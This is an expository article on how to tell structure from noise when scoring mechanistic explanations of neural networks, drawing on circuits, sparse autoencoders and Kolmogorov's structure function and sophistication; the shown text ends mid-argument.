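# Separating structure from noise when scoring mechanistic explanations of neural networks

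## What does it mean for an explanation of a network to fit noise?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so no programmer decides how the network does its job, and looking at the weights does not reveal it. The network passes each input through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts of the network produce its behaviour, and how. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out such an explanation from the weights and activations.

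A mechanistic explanation of a network can be false. It can also overfit, like a wiggly curve that passes through every point on a scatter plot. The curve matches those points exactly, but some of what it matches is accidental and won't recur in new data. Statisticians call the accidental part noise. With networks, it is less obvious what would count as new data, or even where noise could come from, since a network normally computes the same activations every time it is given the same input.

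### One network, explained

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The network maps each input a to a point on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number k is a frequency. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the identity cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. It then scores each candidate answer c in proportion to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is greatest when c is correct. At a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

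Erasing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while erasing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. Mechanistic explanations rarely get much better than this, and this one required a one-layer network and a task with 12,769 possible inputs.

### Circuits, sparse autoencoders and their scores

For language models, researchers mostly settle for partial explanations, and a common kind is a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Its edges are the routes that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that recovers most of the network's performance on some task. To find the edges that matter, researchers use activation patching.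 They run the network on a normal prompt and on a prompt that lacks the relevant cue, then run it again with one component's activation swapped between the two. The change in output measures what that component contributes. Researchers can then measure faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the network does. One such measure is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

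The other common product is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units of explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the hypothesis behind SAEs: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction, and any one activation vector x is a sum of only a few of them. An SAE is a second, smaller model that tries to learn those directions. It computes

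z = f(Ax + b), and then x̂ = Dz + c.

Here A and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and f sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z, together with its column of D, is a latent: the column is the latent's direction and the entry is its strength on this input. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' strengths so that the SAE uses few of them, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. Some variants replace the second term with a cap on the number of active latents. The dictionaries are large. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activations. The residual, x − x̂, is whatever the SAE does not reproduce.

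Four scores dominate the SAE literature. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance compares the residual with the spread of the activations around their mean:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is an average over inputs. A value of 0 means the SAE does no better than always answering with the mean activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Loss recovered, in the form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use in *SAEBench*, looks at the network's behaviour instead. It puts x̂ in place of x inside the running network and measures H\*, the network's error at predicting the next word:

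loss recovered = (H\* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the normal loss, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If the loss is 2 normally, 10 with zeros and 2.8 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 0.9 of the loss.

The fourth score, automatic interpretability, measures how well a description of a latent predicts when it is active. A language model writes the description after reading passages that activate the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict which of a new set of passages, some activating and some random, activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. SAEs with randomly frozen parts score almost as well as ordinary ones (0.87 against 0.90 in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues). The field has no agreed way to choose among such measures. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted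 metrics for faithfulness and completeness among its main open problems.

### Counting in bits

None of these scores has a term for noise. A different branch of mathematics does, and its unit is the bit.

An efficient code gives short names to common events and long names to rare ones. The name of an event with probability p should be log₂(1/p) bits long, so an event with probability 1/8 should get a 3-bit name. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the Shannon-Fano code, a practical code that stays within one bit of this length for every event.

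Kolmogorov complexity doesn't use probabilities. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. For 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program almost always contains the whole string and prints it. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The conditional form, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If y is x written backwards, K(x|y) is tiny however long x is.

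The value of K depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a constant that does not grow with x. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so in practice researchers use a file compressor to get an upper bound, without knowing how far it is above the true value.

A two-part code splits a description into a model and the data given that model. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes the total as L(H) + L(D|H), the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given that hypothesis. Suppose a string of 10,000 bits has 2,000 ones scattered at random. The first part of the code states how many ones there are, which takes about 14 bits. Given that proportion, each 1 takes 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32, or about 7,220 bits for the whole string. The total is far below 10,000 bits, and it separates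 the string's only regularity, described by the 14 bits, from the random arrangement described by the 7,220. Kolmogorov's structure function extends this division to any string.

### Accidents of the sample, accidents of the run

We can test whether a curve overfits its data points by checking it against a second sample. For any n points with distinct horizontal positions, there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less that fits them with no error, but it typically does very badly on new points from the same source, as Grünwald notes. Explanations of networks can fail in the same way, which we can call sampling overfit. The explanation fits accidents of the inputs the researcher used, and the fit disappears on new inputs.

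*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tests for fitted noise by treating a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample. Using three standard language tasks and three models, the study drew 100 new datasets for each by resampling the original prompts, then reran the circuit search on every dataset. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 0.561, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. For circuits of equal size, that means about 72% of edges in common. The circuits were also unfaithful, with an average circuit error of 0.44. They varied partly because an edge's effect depends on the prompt. Even with exact measurements in GPT-2 small, a typical edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its mean, so a few prompts can cause an edge near the cut-off to be included.

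Some of that variation has causes other than overfitting, and Méloux and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one copying task, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed, but in every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and edges found in only one condition also helped in the others. An unstable list of edges can therefore also come from an arbitrary choice among sets of edges that do the same job.

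The modular addition network shows a different failure. Nanda and colleagues trained the same architecture from four other random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights). All four networks also used rotation on a circle, but each used a different set of only three or four frequencies. One used 17, 32, 42 and 51. It shares 42 with the first network, but this is weak evidence of a pattern, since random draws of four and five from the 56 available frequencies would overlap about a third of the time. The explanation "networks add modulo 113 by rotating at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52" therefore contains about 22 bits, the number needed to pick five frequencies out of 56, that describe one training run and not how networks learn the task. This is training-run overfit, in which an explanation still fits on fresh inputs but stops fitting when the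 network is retrained.

The usual remedy, testing on held-out inputs, cannot detect when an explanation fits an accident of one training run. The same network, with the same weights, uses frequency 14 on every input, so a researcher could check all 12,769 pairs and find the explanation right every time. Detecting the problem requires comparing networks from different training runs, but training is expensive and most language models are trained only once.

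Whether the 22 bits are a mistake depends on which networks the explanation is meant to cover. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes studying one particular network from looking for general truths about networks. Someone who wants to edit or audit this network needs to know about frequency 14, which is part of the mechanism for that purpose. It is noise if the explanation is also supposed to hold for other networks. Trott argues that most interpretability research is meant to generalize in this way, and the way papers refer to "the" circuit for a task suggests the same.

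In larger networks, too, some facts are stable across training runs and others are not. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous word, in nine training runs at each of four model sizes. The heads consistently formed about a thousand steps into training, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) matched each head to its most similar counterpart in the same layer of retrained copies. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. An account that names a particular middle-layer head is therefore less well supported than one that specifies what kind of head will form.

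SAEs are themselves trained, so their features can also depend on the random seed of that training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) retrained only the SAE and found that, with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. This may be less of a problem than it sounds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable latents carry most of the signal, while the unstable ones matter little individually and are often different ways of dividing the same small subspace. Here too, the coarser description is reproducible even though its details depend on the seed.

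### Two explanations that should score nothing

Leaving out fine detail can keep an explanation from fitting noise, but it can also remove the mechanism. In the extreme case, the explanation is just "the network adds modulo 113". This is true on every input and for every successful retraining, so it overfits nothing, but it doesn't identify any part of the network or describe how the addition happens. Any score that rewards only stability or brevity will rank it first.

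At the opposite limit, an explanation copies the network. A circuit that includes every edge has a circuit error of zero because it is the network, and it explains no more than a program that prints a string by quoting it. The usual defence is to score sparsity as well as faithfulness, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and give no insight. Such an SAE is a lookup table with one latent for each activation it might receive. It would score perfectly on explained variance, loss recovered and sparsity together, because L0 counts only the latents in use, not the size of the dictionary.

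A two-part code counts the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to specify the string given the model, so neither an empty model nor a copy of the string gives a short total. For the string with 2,000 ones, the empty model "some string of 10,000 bits" takes almost no bits to describe but leaves 10,000 bits to specify. The model "exactly this string", written out in full, takes 10,000 bits and leaves none. The model that states the proportion of ones gives a total more than 2,700 bits shorter than either.

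With a real network, it is much harder to tell at what point more detail stops describing the mechanism. An explanation can describe this network as adding modulo 113 or, more specifically, as rotating points on a circle. It can then add the five frequencies and, after those, the measured coefficients. At frequency 14, for example, the two products in the cosine identity have weights of 44.6 and 43.6, although the identity requires equal weights. Each added detail matches this network more closely. But some networks trained on the same task average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both methods as versions of one more abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and a handful of frequencies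 together identify it. On that view, even the way the network combines the points is a detail that training could have settled differently.

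## How does Kolmogorov's structure function divide data into structure and noise?

In 1973, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way of doing statistics without probability. He described it at a conference in Tallinn and again in Moscow in April 1974, but published only an abstract of a few lines. According to *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023), the only first-hand record of the Tallinn talk is a photograph of him at a blackboard with the definition on it. In 1981, he presented a different test for a good model at a Moscow seminar. Nobody there asked how it related to the earlier one, apparently because nobody had heard of the earlier one. In 2004, Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that both tests lead to the same curve.

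### Models as sets of strings

The data is a string x of n bits, and a model of x is any finite set S of strings that contains x. For example, the set of all 1,000-bit strings is a model of every 1,000-bit string, and the set of 1,000-bit strings with 250 ones is a model of each string in that smaller set. The complexity of a model, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and stops.

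Given the list, we can identify x by its position, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members in S. The two-part code therefore takes K(S) + log₂|S| bits, which is at least K(x), apart from a constant.

Using sets as models makes little difference, even though most statistical models are probability distributions. From any computable distribution P, we can form the set of strings whose probability is roughly that of x or higher. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that this set models x as well as P does, up to terms that grow only as log n. With a distribution, the second part of the code has length log₂(1/P(x)).

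The structure function records the best trade between the two parts:

h(a) = the smallest log₂|S| among models S of x with K(S) ≤ a.

If the model, a set S containing x, may use at most a bits, h(a) is the fewest bits still needed to single out x. Each extra model bit can shorten this remainder by at least one bit. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) explain in *Algorithmic statistics* that we can divide the list of members of S into 2^s equal parts and use the part containing x as the new model. The new model is about s bits more complex, and its remainder is s bits shorter. This works for any data, even coin tosses, so a one-for-one trade is no evidence of structure. A model captures structure when its extra bits shorten the remainder by more bits than they add to the model.

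### A string with 250 ones

Suppose a string of 1,000 bits has 250 ones and no other regularity, and its length is known. Here are four models of it.

| Model | Bits in the model | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All strings with 250 ones | 10 | 806 | 816 |
| The same, with the first 100 bits fixed | 91 | 725 | 816 |
| This string only | 816 | 0 | 816 |

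The number of ones could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating it takes about 10 bits. There are about 2^806 strings with 250 ones, so those 10 bits reduce the remainder by about 194 bits.

Now suppose that the model also fixes the first 100 bits, of which 25 are ones. In a string where a quarter of the bits are ones, an efficient code uses 2 bits for each 1 and 0.415 for each 0. Fixing the first 100 bits therefore adds 25 × 2 + 75 × 0.415, or about 81 bits, to the model. The other 900 bits contain 225 ones, which can fall in about 2^725 arrangements, so the remainder shrinks by the same 81 bits and the total stays at 816. The total would still be 816 if we went on fixing bits until the model contained only this string.

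### The sufficiency line

Since no two-part code is shorter than K(x), the graph of h can't go below the line K(x) − a, called the sufficiency line. In the example, K(x) is about 816. The curve starts at 1,000, 184 bits above the line, and reaches it once the model has about 10 bits. From there it follows the line down to zero.

A model on the line is a sufficient statistic. The term comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wanted a statistic to summarise everything relevant in a sample. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi compare the two uses in *Algorithmic Statistics*. When someone tosses a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient in Fisher's sense, because once we know it, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whatever the bias, so the order gives no further information about the coin. Separate counts for the odd and even tosses are also sufficient, but they are not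 minimal, because they include detail irrelevant to the bias.

In Kolmogorov's version, the minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest model on the line, at the point where the curve first touches it. The bits in this model are the structure in x and the remaining bits are noise, so the example has 10 bits of structure and 806 of noise. To the left of that point, even the best models underfit because they miss regularities that would shorten the total description. To the right, they overfit, and every added model bit records one bit of noise.

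Total code length doesn't distinguish the last three rows of the table. In the previous section, a copy of the string had a longer total code than the model that stated the proportion of ones, because the copy was written out in full. Here the copy can use the shortest program for x, so it ties. The rule must therefore prefer the simplest of the tied models, or a perfect overfit would count as a best model.

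*Orbits as Strong Models* (2026) further divides the model's description into two parts. The first is a hypothesis that sorts all strings into classes, and the second identifies the class that contains x. In the example, the hypothesis is "sort strings by their number of ones", which takes very few bits to state. Identifying the class with 250 ones takes nearly all of the 10 bits.

If the data are the modular addition network's weights, the 22 bits that specify its five frequencies resemble the first 100 bits of the string. Naming the frequencies in the model moves those 22 bits from the second part of the code to the first, which does not shorten the total code unless some simpler rule predicts which frequencies training will select. By this standard the 22 bits are noise, meaning detail that no shorter rule accounts for.

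### Typical members

Kolmogorov's other test for a model was whether x is a typical member of it. The randomness deficiency measures how far x falls short:

δ(x|S) = log₂|S| − K(x|S).

The first term is the length of x's position in the list, and the second is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given S. If x has no special feature within S, its position is the shortest way to specify it, so the deficiency is near zero. A large deficiency means that x has some regularity that S leaves out.

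Large deficiencies are rare. Vereshchagin and Shen show that the share of a set's members with a deficiency above c bits is at most about 2^−c, so at most about one in a thousand exceeds 10 bits. A string with a small deficiency also has every simple property that nearly all members of the set share. In Vereshchagin and Vitányi's example, a sender can transmit only the fact that a picture shows rain, and the receiver can put the drops in at random. The new picture serves just as well as the original, even though every drop is different.

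In the example, our string has a deficiency of about 184 bits in the set of all 1,000-bit strings and about zero in the set of those with 250 ones. A string whose 250 ones all fall in even positions also belongs to the second set, but it is far from typical there. Only about 2^495 strings have this pattern, so its deficiency is a little over 300 bits. Adding "in even positions" to the model makes its description a few bits longer and removes nearly all of that deficiency.

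Finding a model for which the data is typical is different from finding the data's true source. Suppose 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up tails. Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out that a method that answered "a fair coin" would be a bad one, even though it happened to be right. A fair coin would almost never produce such data, and a model that leaves out the data's one obvious regularity explains nothing about it.

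### Why the shortest code also gives the best fit

Two more functions complete the picture. The best-fit function β(a) is the smallest deficiency that x has in any model of complexity at most a. The minimum description length function λ(a) is the shortest two-part code with such a model. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty weight in SAE training.) The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi relates all three:

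β(a) = h(a) + a − K(x) = λ(a) − K(x), up to terms logarithmic in n.

So the height of the curve above the sufficiency line is the deficiency of the best-fitting model at that complexity. In the example, the formula gives 1,000 + 0 − 816 = 184 at a = 0, which matches the deficiency found earlier.

Half of this is easy. One way to describe x is to describe S and then describe x given S, so K(x) is at most K(S) + K(x|S). Rearranging gives

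δ(x|S) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| − K(x).

A model whose two-part code is close to the shortest possible must therefore fit the data well. Gács and colleagues knew this and asked whether the converse held.

Kolmogorov's structure function doesn't separate structure from noise for single models, as a counterexample from Vereshchagin and Shen shows. They model a random n-bit string x with the set of all n-bit strings, then remove another random string y from the set. The string x is as typical as before, so the fit is excellent, but the model's description now has to include y. This adds about n bits, which makes the code about twice as long as it should be.

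The theorem still holds because it compares the best models at each complexity, and we can always remove such padding. Suppose a model S has complexity i and 2^j members, and contains k bits of information that x does not determine. Then x must belong to about 2^k different sets that are as simple and as small as S. (If it belonged to fewer, we could pick S out from x with a short index, and S would contain less than k bits of unrelated information.) There are at most about 2^i such sets, with at most 2^(i+j) entries between them. So at most 2^(i+j−k) strings can appear in 2^k or more of the sets, and x is one of them. A program can list these strings, and cutting the list into portions gives a new model of x whose two-part code is k bits shorter. A refined version of the argument gives a model that is k bits simpler than S and fits x just as well.

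The theorem matters because we can't search for a good fit directly, since no algorithm can approximate the best-fit function steadily from above or from below. Code length is easier to work with because a search can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest two-part code found so far. That code can only get shorter, but K is uncomputable, so we never know when the search has finished. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe minimising code length as the only known way to find a model in which the data is as typical as possible. The guarantee holds with certainty for each individual string, even if the true source is not among the models considered. It is also the theoretical case for practical minimum description length methods, which use computable codes.

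The second part of the code is measured by log₂|S| rather than K(x|S), the length of the shortest description of x given the model. If K(x|S) were used, a fair coin would tie with "always zero" as a model of 1,000 zeros, because "print 1,000 zeros" is a short program whatever the model is. Yet the string is as untypical of a fair coin as a string can be. Using log₂|S| prevents this tie because only regularities captured by the model itself can then shorten the second part.

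The logarithmic terms limit what the theorem implies for short strings. For 1,000 bits, log₂ n is about 10, and the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant. The 184-bit gap in the example is probably larger than the resulting error, but the theorem is too imprecise to determine whether the curve first touches the line at 10 bits or at 25.

### Which curves can occur

A structure function starts at or below n, then falls by at least one bit for each bit added to the model until it reaches zero at about K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that every curve that satisfies these constraints is the structure function of some string, up to logarithmic terms and the number of bits needed to describe the curve.

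Two strings can therefore have the same length and K(x), say 1,000 bits and 500 bits, but entirely different structure. Suppose the first consists of 500 random bits followed by 500 zeros. A very short model, "the second half is all zeros", leaves 500 bits, so the curve touches the line almost immediately. The second string has the highest curve that the constraints allow. A 400-bit model still leaves 600 bits, which is no better than copying out the string's first 400 bits. The curve drops to zero only at about 500 bits, where the model is the string itself. Vereshchagin and Shen call such strings antistochastic. They construct one by listing all the sets that would put a string below the desired curve, then taking the first string that belongs to none of them.

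Kolmogorov drew this distinction in his 1974 abstract. He wrote that an object with no simple description is random in a "negative" sense, but that it is "positively" random only if the curve settles into its one-for-one decline at a relatively small complexity. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) expresses the same condition by requiring that the excess, the height of the curve above the sufficiency line, already be small when a is small. Kolmogorov asked Leonid Levin how the curve could behave, and Levin proved an early version of the result about shapes. He never published it because he doubted that the strange strings could exist in the physical world.

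### Curves with several steps

Other curves lie between these extremes and fall in several steps. Each steep drop marks a model that captures some regularity. Between drops, each extra bit of model only copies out a bit of data, so the curve falls by one bit. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, interpret the steps as levels of description. They call the model at the bottom of each drop a minimal partial model, and they propose that emergence, the appearance of new properties in a large system, is what we observe when data has several such models.

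They prove three results about these models, all up to logarithmic terms. First, the height of each drop equals the fall in randomness deficiency from one partial model to the next, so it measures how much more regularity the new model accounts for. Second, each partial model can be computed from the data with a little extra information, so almost all the information it contains is about the data. Third, a more complex partial model contains most of the information in the simpler ones.

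Their main example is a simulated gas. N particles move on a square grid of side L, each going left, right, up or down, bouncing off the walls and passing through one another. The data records the particles' positions at each of T time steps, but not their directions. One model is the set of all histories that the rules allow for those values of N, L and T. This model takes few bits to state, and the remaining bits specify the starting positions and directions. The number of remaining bits doesn't depend on how long the simulation runs, because the rules determine everything after the start.

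We could simplify this model by giving only the number of binary digits in T, not its exact value. If T has no pattern, the model loses as many bits as the remainder gains, so this is not a new level of description. The same exchange occurs when we fix the first 100 bits of the earlier string.

The starting conditions look like noise, and someone interested in gases could reasonably leave them unmodelled. But in the simulation they come from a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a short seed into a long string that looks random. A model that includes the generator needs more bits, but it reduces the remainder to little more than the seed, so the curve drops again at a larger model size. If a programmer typed the seed by hand, modelling that person's preference for certain keys could produce yet another drop.

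Bédard and Bergeron sketch this curve but do not compute it. Each known model gives only an upper bound on the structure function, so what looks like noise may be structure that nobody has found yet. Similarly, a residual that looks random under the best available explanation of a network could have a short description that the researchers missed.

A partial model can also be the right explanation for its size. If a researcher can use only a short model, the best one of that length may underfit badly and still describe a real level of the system.

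Some search methods skip such levels, however. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) replaces K(S) with a computable complexity measure. It then compares choosing a model under a complexity limit with choosing one by minimising the remainder plus a penalty for each unit of complexity. The two methods agree fully only if the curve is convex, and a stepped curve is not. Suppose the best models with 0, 200 and 300 bits leave remainders of 1,000, 700 and 100 bits. The 200-bit model is a real level of description, since it shortens the total by 100 bits. But it beats the empty model only when the penalty per model bit is below 1.5 bits of remainder, and it beats the 300-bit model only when the penalty is above 6. A limit of 200 bits selects this model, but no penalty can, because no value meets both conditions.

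### Larger models, rarer facts

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the structure function, in its version with probability distributions, to propose an explanation for why language models improve with size. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, so it assigns a probability P(x) to a whole body of text x. The second part of the code, log₂(1/P(x)), is then the model's total training loss in bits. The structure function gives the lowest loss that any model of a given complexity could achieve, so it is a theoretical lower bound on scaling curves, the measured graphs of loss against model size.

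The structure function also suggests an order of learning. A model with few bits should use them first on whatever most shortens the description of the data. Grammar comes first because it applies to every sentence, followed by common facts and then rarer ones. Once the model has captured the minimal sufficient statistic, only noise is left, such as which of several equivalent phrasings a writer happened to use. Memorising this noise lowers the training loss without improving predictions on new text.

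Pan and colleagues derive a formula for how the avoidable loss on facts shrinks as a model's capacity grows. Suppose the i-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to i^−s, for some s above 1. A model with a capacity of C bits can store a number of facts roughly proportional to C, and it does best to store the most common ones. The facts it misses have a combined frequency proportional to C^(1−s), and the avoidable loss shrinks at the same rate. With s = 1.5, a model needs four times the capacity to halve the avoidable loss. The full proof assumes that the error on each fact falls at least exponentially with the bits used to store it, and that the model divides its capacity optimally.

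To test the prediction, they trained language models of different sizes on synthetic facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. They sorted the facts into four classes by frequency. In small models, the loss fell only for the most common class, and it began to fall for the rarer classes as the models grew. For each model size, there was a frequency below which models failed to learn facts even after sufficient training and gave made-up answers.

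These results support the predicted order, but they don't show that trained networks come close to the structure function. A network's parameter count is only a rough proxy for the length of its shortest description, and training isn't guaranteed to find the best model of a given size. The data was also built to have the frequencies the theory assumes.

A second experiment removed that assumption by making every individual equally common. The loss curve was no longer smooth. Loss stayed almost flat as the models grew, dropped sharply once they passed a critical size, and then levelled off. Pan and colleagues explain that the models had no reason to learn any one individual first, so small models learned almost nothing about anyone, and larger ones learned some of the properties of most individuals at about the same model size.

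## Can the amount of structure in data be defined objectively?

If the minimal sufficient statistic holds the structure in a string, its length in bits should measure how much structure there is. Theorists have proposed this measure several times, most often under the name sophistication. Sophistication has trouble meeting two requirements for an objective measure. Such a measure shouldn't depend on choices unrelated to the data, such as the programming language, and it should be high for data that people recognise as richly structured.

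### Sophistication and its variants

Moshe Koppel introduced the term in the 1980s. As Vitányi restates it in *Meaningful Information*, a model of x is a total function f, meaning a program that stops on every input, and the remainder is the shortest input d for which f(d) = x. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(f) for which K(f) plus the length of d equals K(x), up to a constant. Vitányi proves that finite sets, probability distributions and total functions all give the same amount of structure, up to logarithmic terms. With sets, the definition is:

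soph_c(x) = the smallest K(S) among models S of x with K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

The slack c is the number of bits by which the two-part code may exceed the shortest description. Some slack is necessary because, as *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) points out, a two-part code also encodes where the model ends and the remainder begins, which a one-part program doesn't need. A variant drops the condition on code length and requires only that x be a typical member of S. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) calls the two versions basically equivalent, because by the theorem relating code length to fit, they agree once c grows by a logarithmic term.

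A small change in c can greatly change a string's sophistication. Vitányi proves that for every length n, some string has a sophistication of at least n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. For 1,000 bits this is about 983. Sophistication can't exceed K(x), so K(x) for that string is also at least about 983, and the model "all 1,000-bit strings" gives a code only a few dozen bits longer than the shortest one. If we raise c by those few dozen bits, the string's sophistication falls from about 983 to almost nothing.

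Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed coarse sophistication to deal with this instability, as *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) recounts. It charges for the slack instead of fixing it in advance:

csoph(x) = the smallest value of soph_c(x) + c over all c.

The unstable string now scores at most a few dozen bits. For any n-bit string x, the set of all n-bit strings is a model with n − K(x) bits of slack, and the set containing only x is a model that takes K(x) bits to describe. The smaller of these two numbers is at most n/2, so coarse sophistication can never be much above n/2.

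The values below ignore constants and assume the string's length is known. The last row is the antistochastic string from the previous section, whose only good model is the string itself.

| String of 1,000 bits | K(x) | Sophistication, small c | Coarse sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 ones, otherwise random | 816 | 10 | 10 |
| Antistochastic | 500 | 500 | 500 |

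The constant string scores zero because the set containing only that string is very simple. The random string scores zero because it is typical of the set of all strings, or in Koppel's version because the function that copies its input is a good enough model. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd had the same aim when they defined effective complexity as the length of the shortest description of an object's regularities alone. Effective complexity is also near zero for constant and random strings, and Vitányi presents sophistication as its formal treatment.

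### A search can find patterns but not rule them out

Sophistication is uncomputable. A search can approximate the structure function from above, but it cannot approximate the best-fit function from either side. Even for one fixed model S, Vereshchagin and Shen note that an algorithm can approximate the randomness deficiency only from below. A longer search may find shorter descriptions of x given S, and each one raises the lower bound on the deficiency. A search can therefore show that a pattern remains, but no procedure can certify that the remainder is noise.

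Knowing K(x) wouldn't help much. Vitányi cites a proof that no algorithm given both x and K(x) can approximate the sophistication of every string to within n/(10 log n) bits, which is about 5,000 bits for a string of a million bits. Penalizing the slack, as coarse sophistication does, doesn't help either. Bauwens shows in *m-sophistication* that no algorithm can approximate coarse sophistication from above or below, even with a very large error allowed.

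This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because it applies to all of statistics. Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, recall the gamblers who spent their lives looking for the laws of roulette. Scientists now accept independent tosses of a fair coin as an adequate model of coin-tossing data, but someone could still find a regularity in the same data. Such a discovery would refute the hypothesis that the remainder is noise, though nothing can prove that hypothesis. It is still worth testing, and a definition can be objective even if nobody can compute the quantity it defines.

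### No provable examples

A second limit concerns proof. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adapts a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's to show that, for any formal system of mathematics, there is a constant L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has sophistication above L. On typical machines, L is no more than a few thousand bits.

Suppose the system could prove "the sophistication of x is above L" for some x. We could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and prints the string x from that statement. The program only has to include the axioms and the number L, so for large enough L it is shorter than L bits. The string it prints therefore has a K below L. Since sophistication can't exceed K, the string's sophistication is also below L, which contradicts the proof.

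The same limit applies to K, but K has remained useful. Nobody can prove that a particular string of a million coin tosses has a K near a million, but a counting argument shows that nearly all such strings do, so we can be confident that a string we generate by tossing a coin does too. This method doesn't work for high sophistication, because nearly all strings have a sophistication near zero. Theorists know that highly sophisticated strings exist, but they can't identify one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* contrasts the few thousand bits of L with the terabytes of information that frontier AI models have encoded.

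### Models that hide the structure

The most direct challenge is *Two Problems for Sophistication* (Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, 2015), which argues that many existing definitions are unsound and that an objective one may be impossible. Their slides, *The problem of Sophistication*, set out three requirements. The measure should count structural information. Neither the measure nor its distance from K(x) should have an upper limit. Changing the universal machine, the interpreter that runs the programs, should shift the measure by at most a constant, as it does K.

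Some early definitions fail the last requirement. The shortest program for x names a machine and then gives that machine's input, and these definitions count the bits in the name. But a name can be arbitrarily longer than necessary. Bloem and colleagues describe a legitimate universal machine that identifies machine number i by a row of 2^i zeros. This hardly changes K, because a program can name one efficient interpreter in a fixed number of bits and write everything else in that interpreter's language. But a simple machine whose name normally takes 400 bits would now have a name too long to fit in the observable universe. *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012) calls this the nickname problem. The remedy is to measure a model by K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes it, whatever its name.

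That remedy leaves two difficulties. The first, underfitting, arises because a universal machine counts as a model. It has a fixed size and can reproduce any x from the shortest program for x, so all the structure ends up in the remainder. Vitányi proves that if we allow such models, every string has a sophistication of zero, up to a constant. He therefore requires models to be total functions, which excludes universal machines because some programs never stop.

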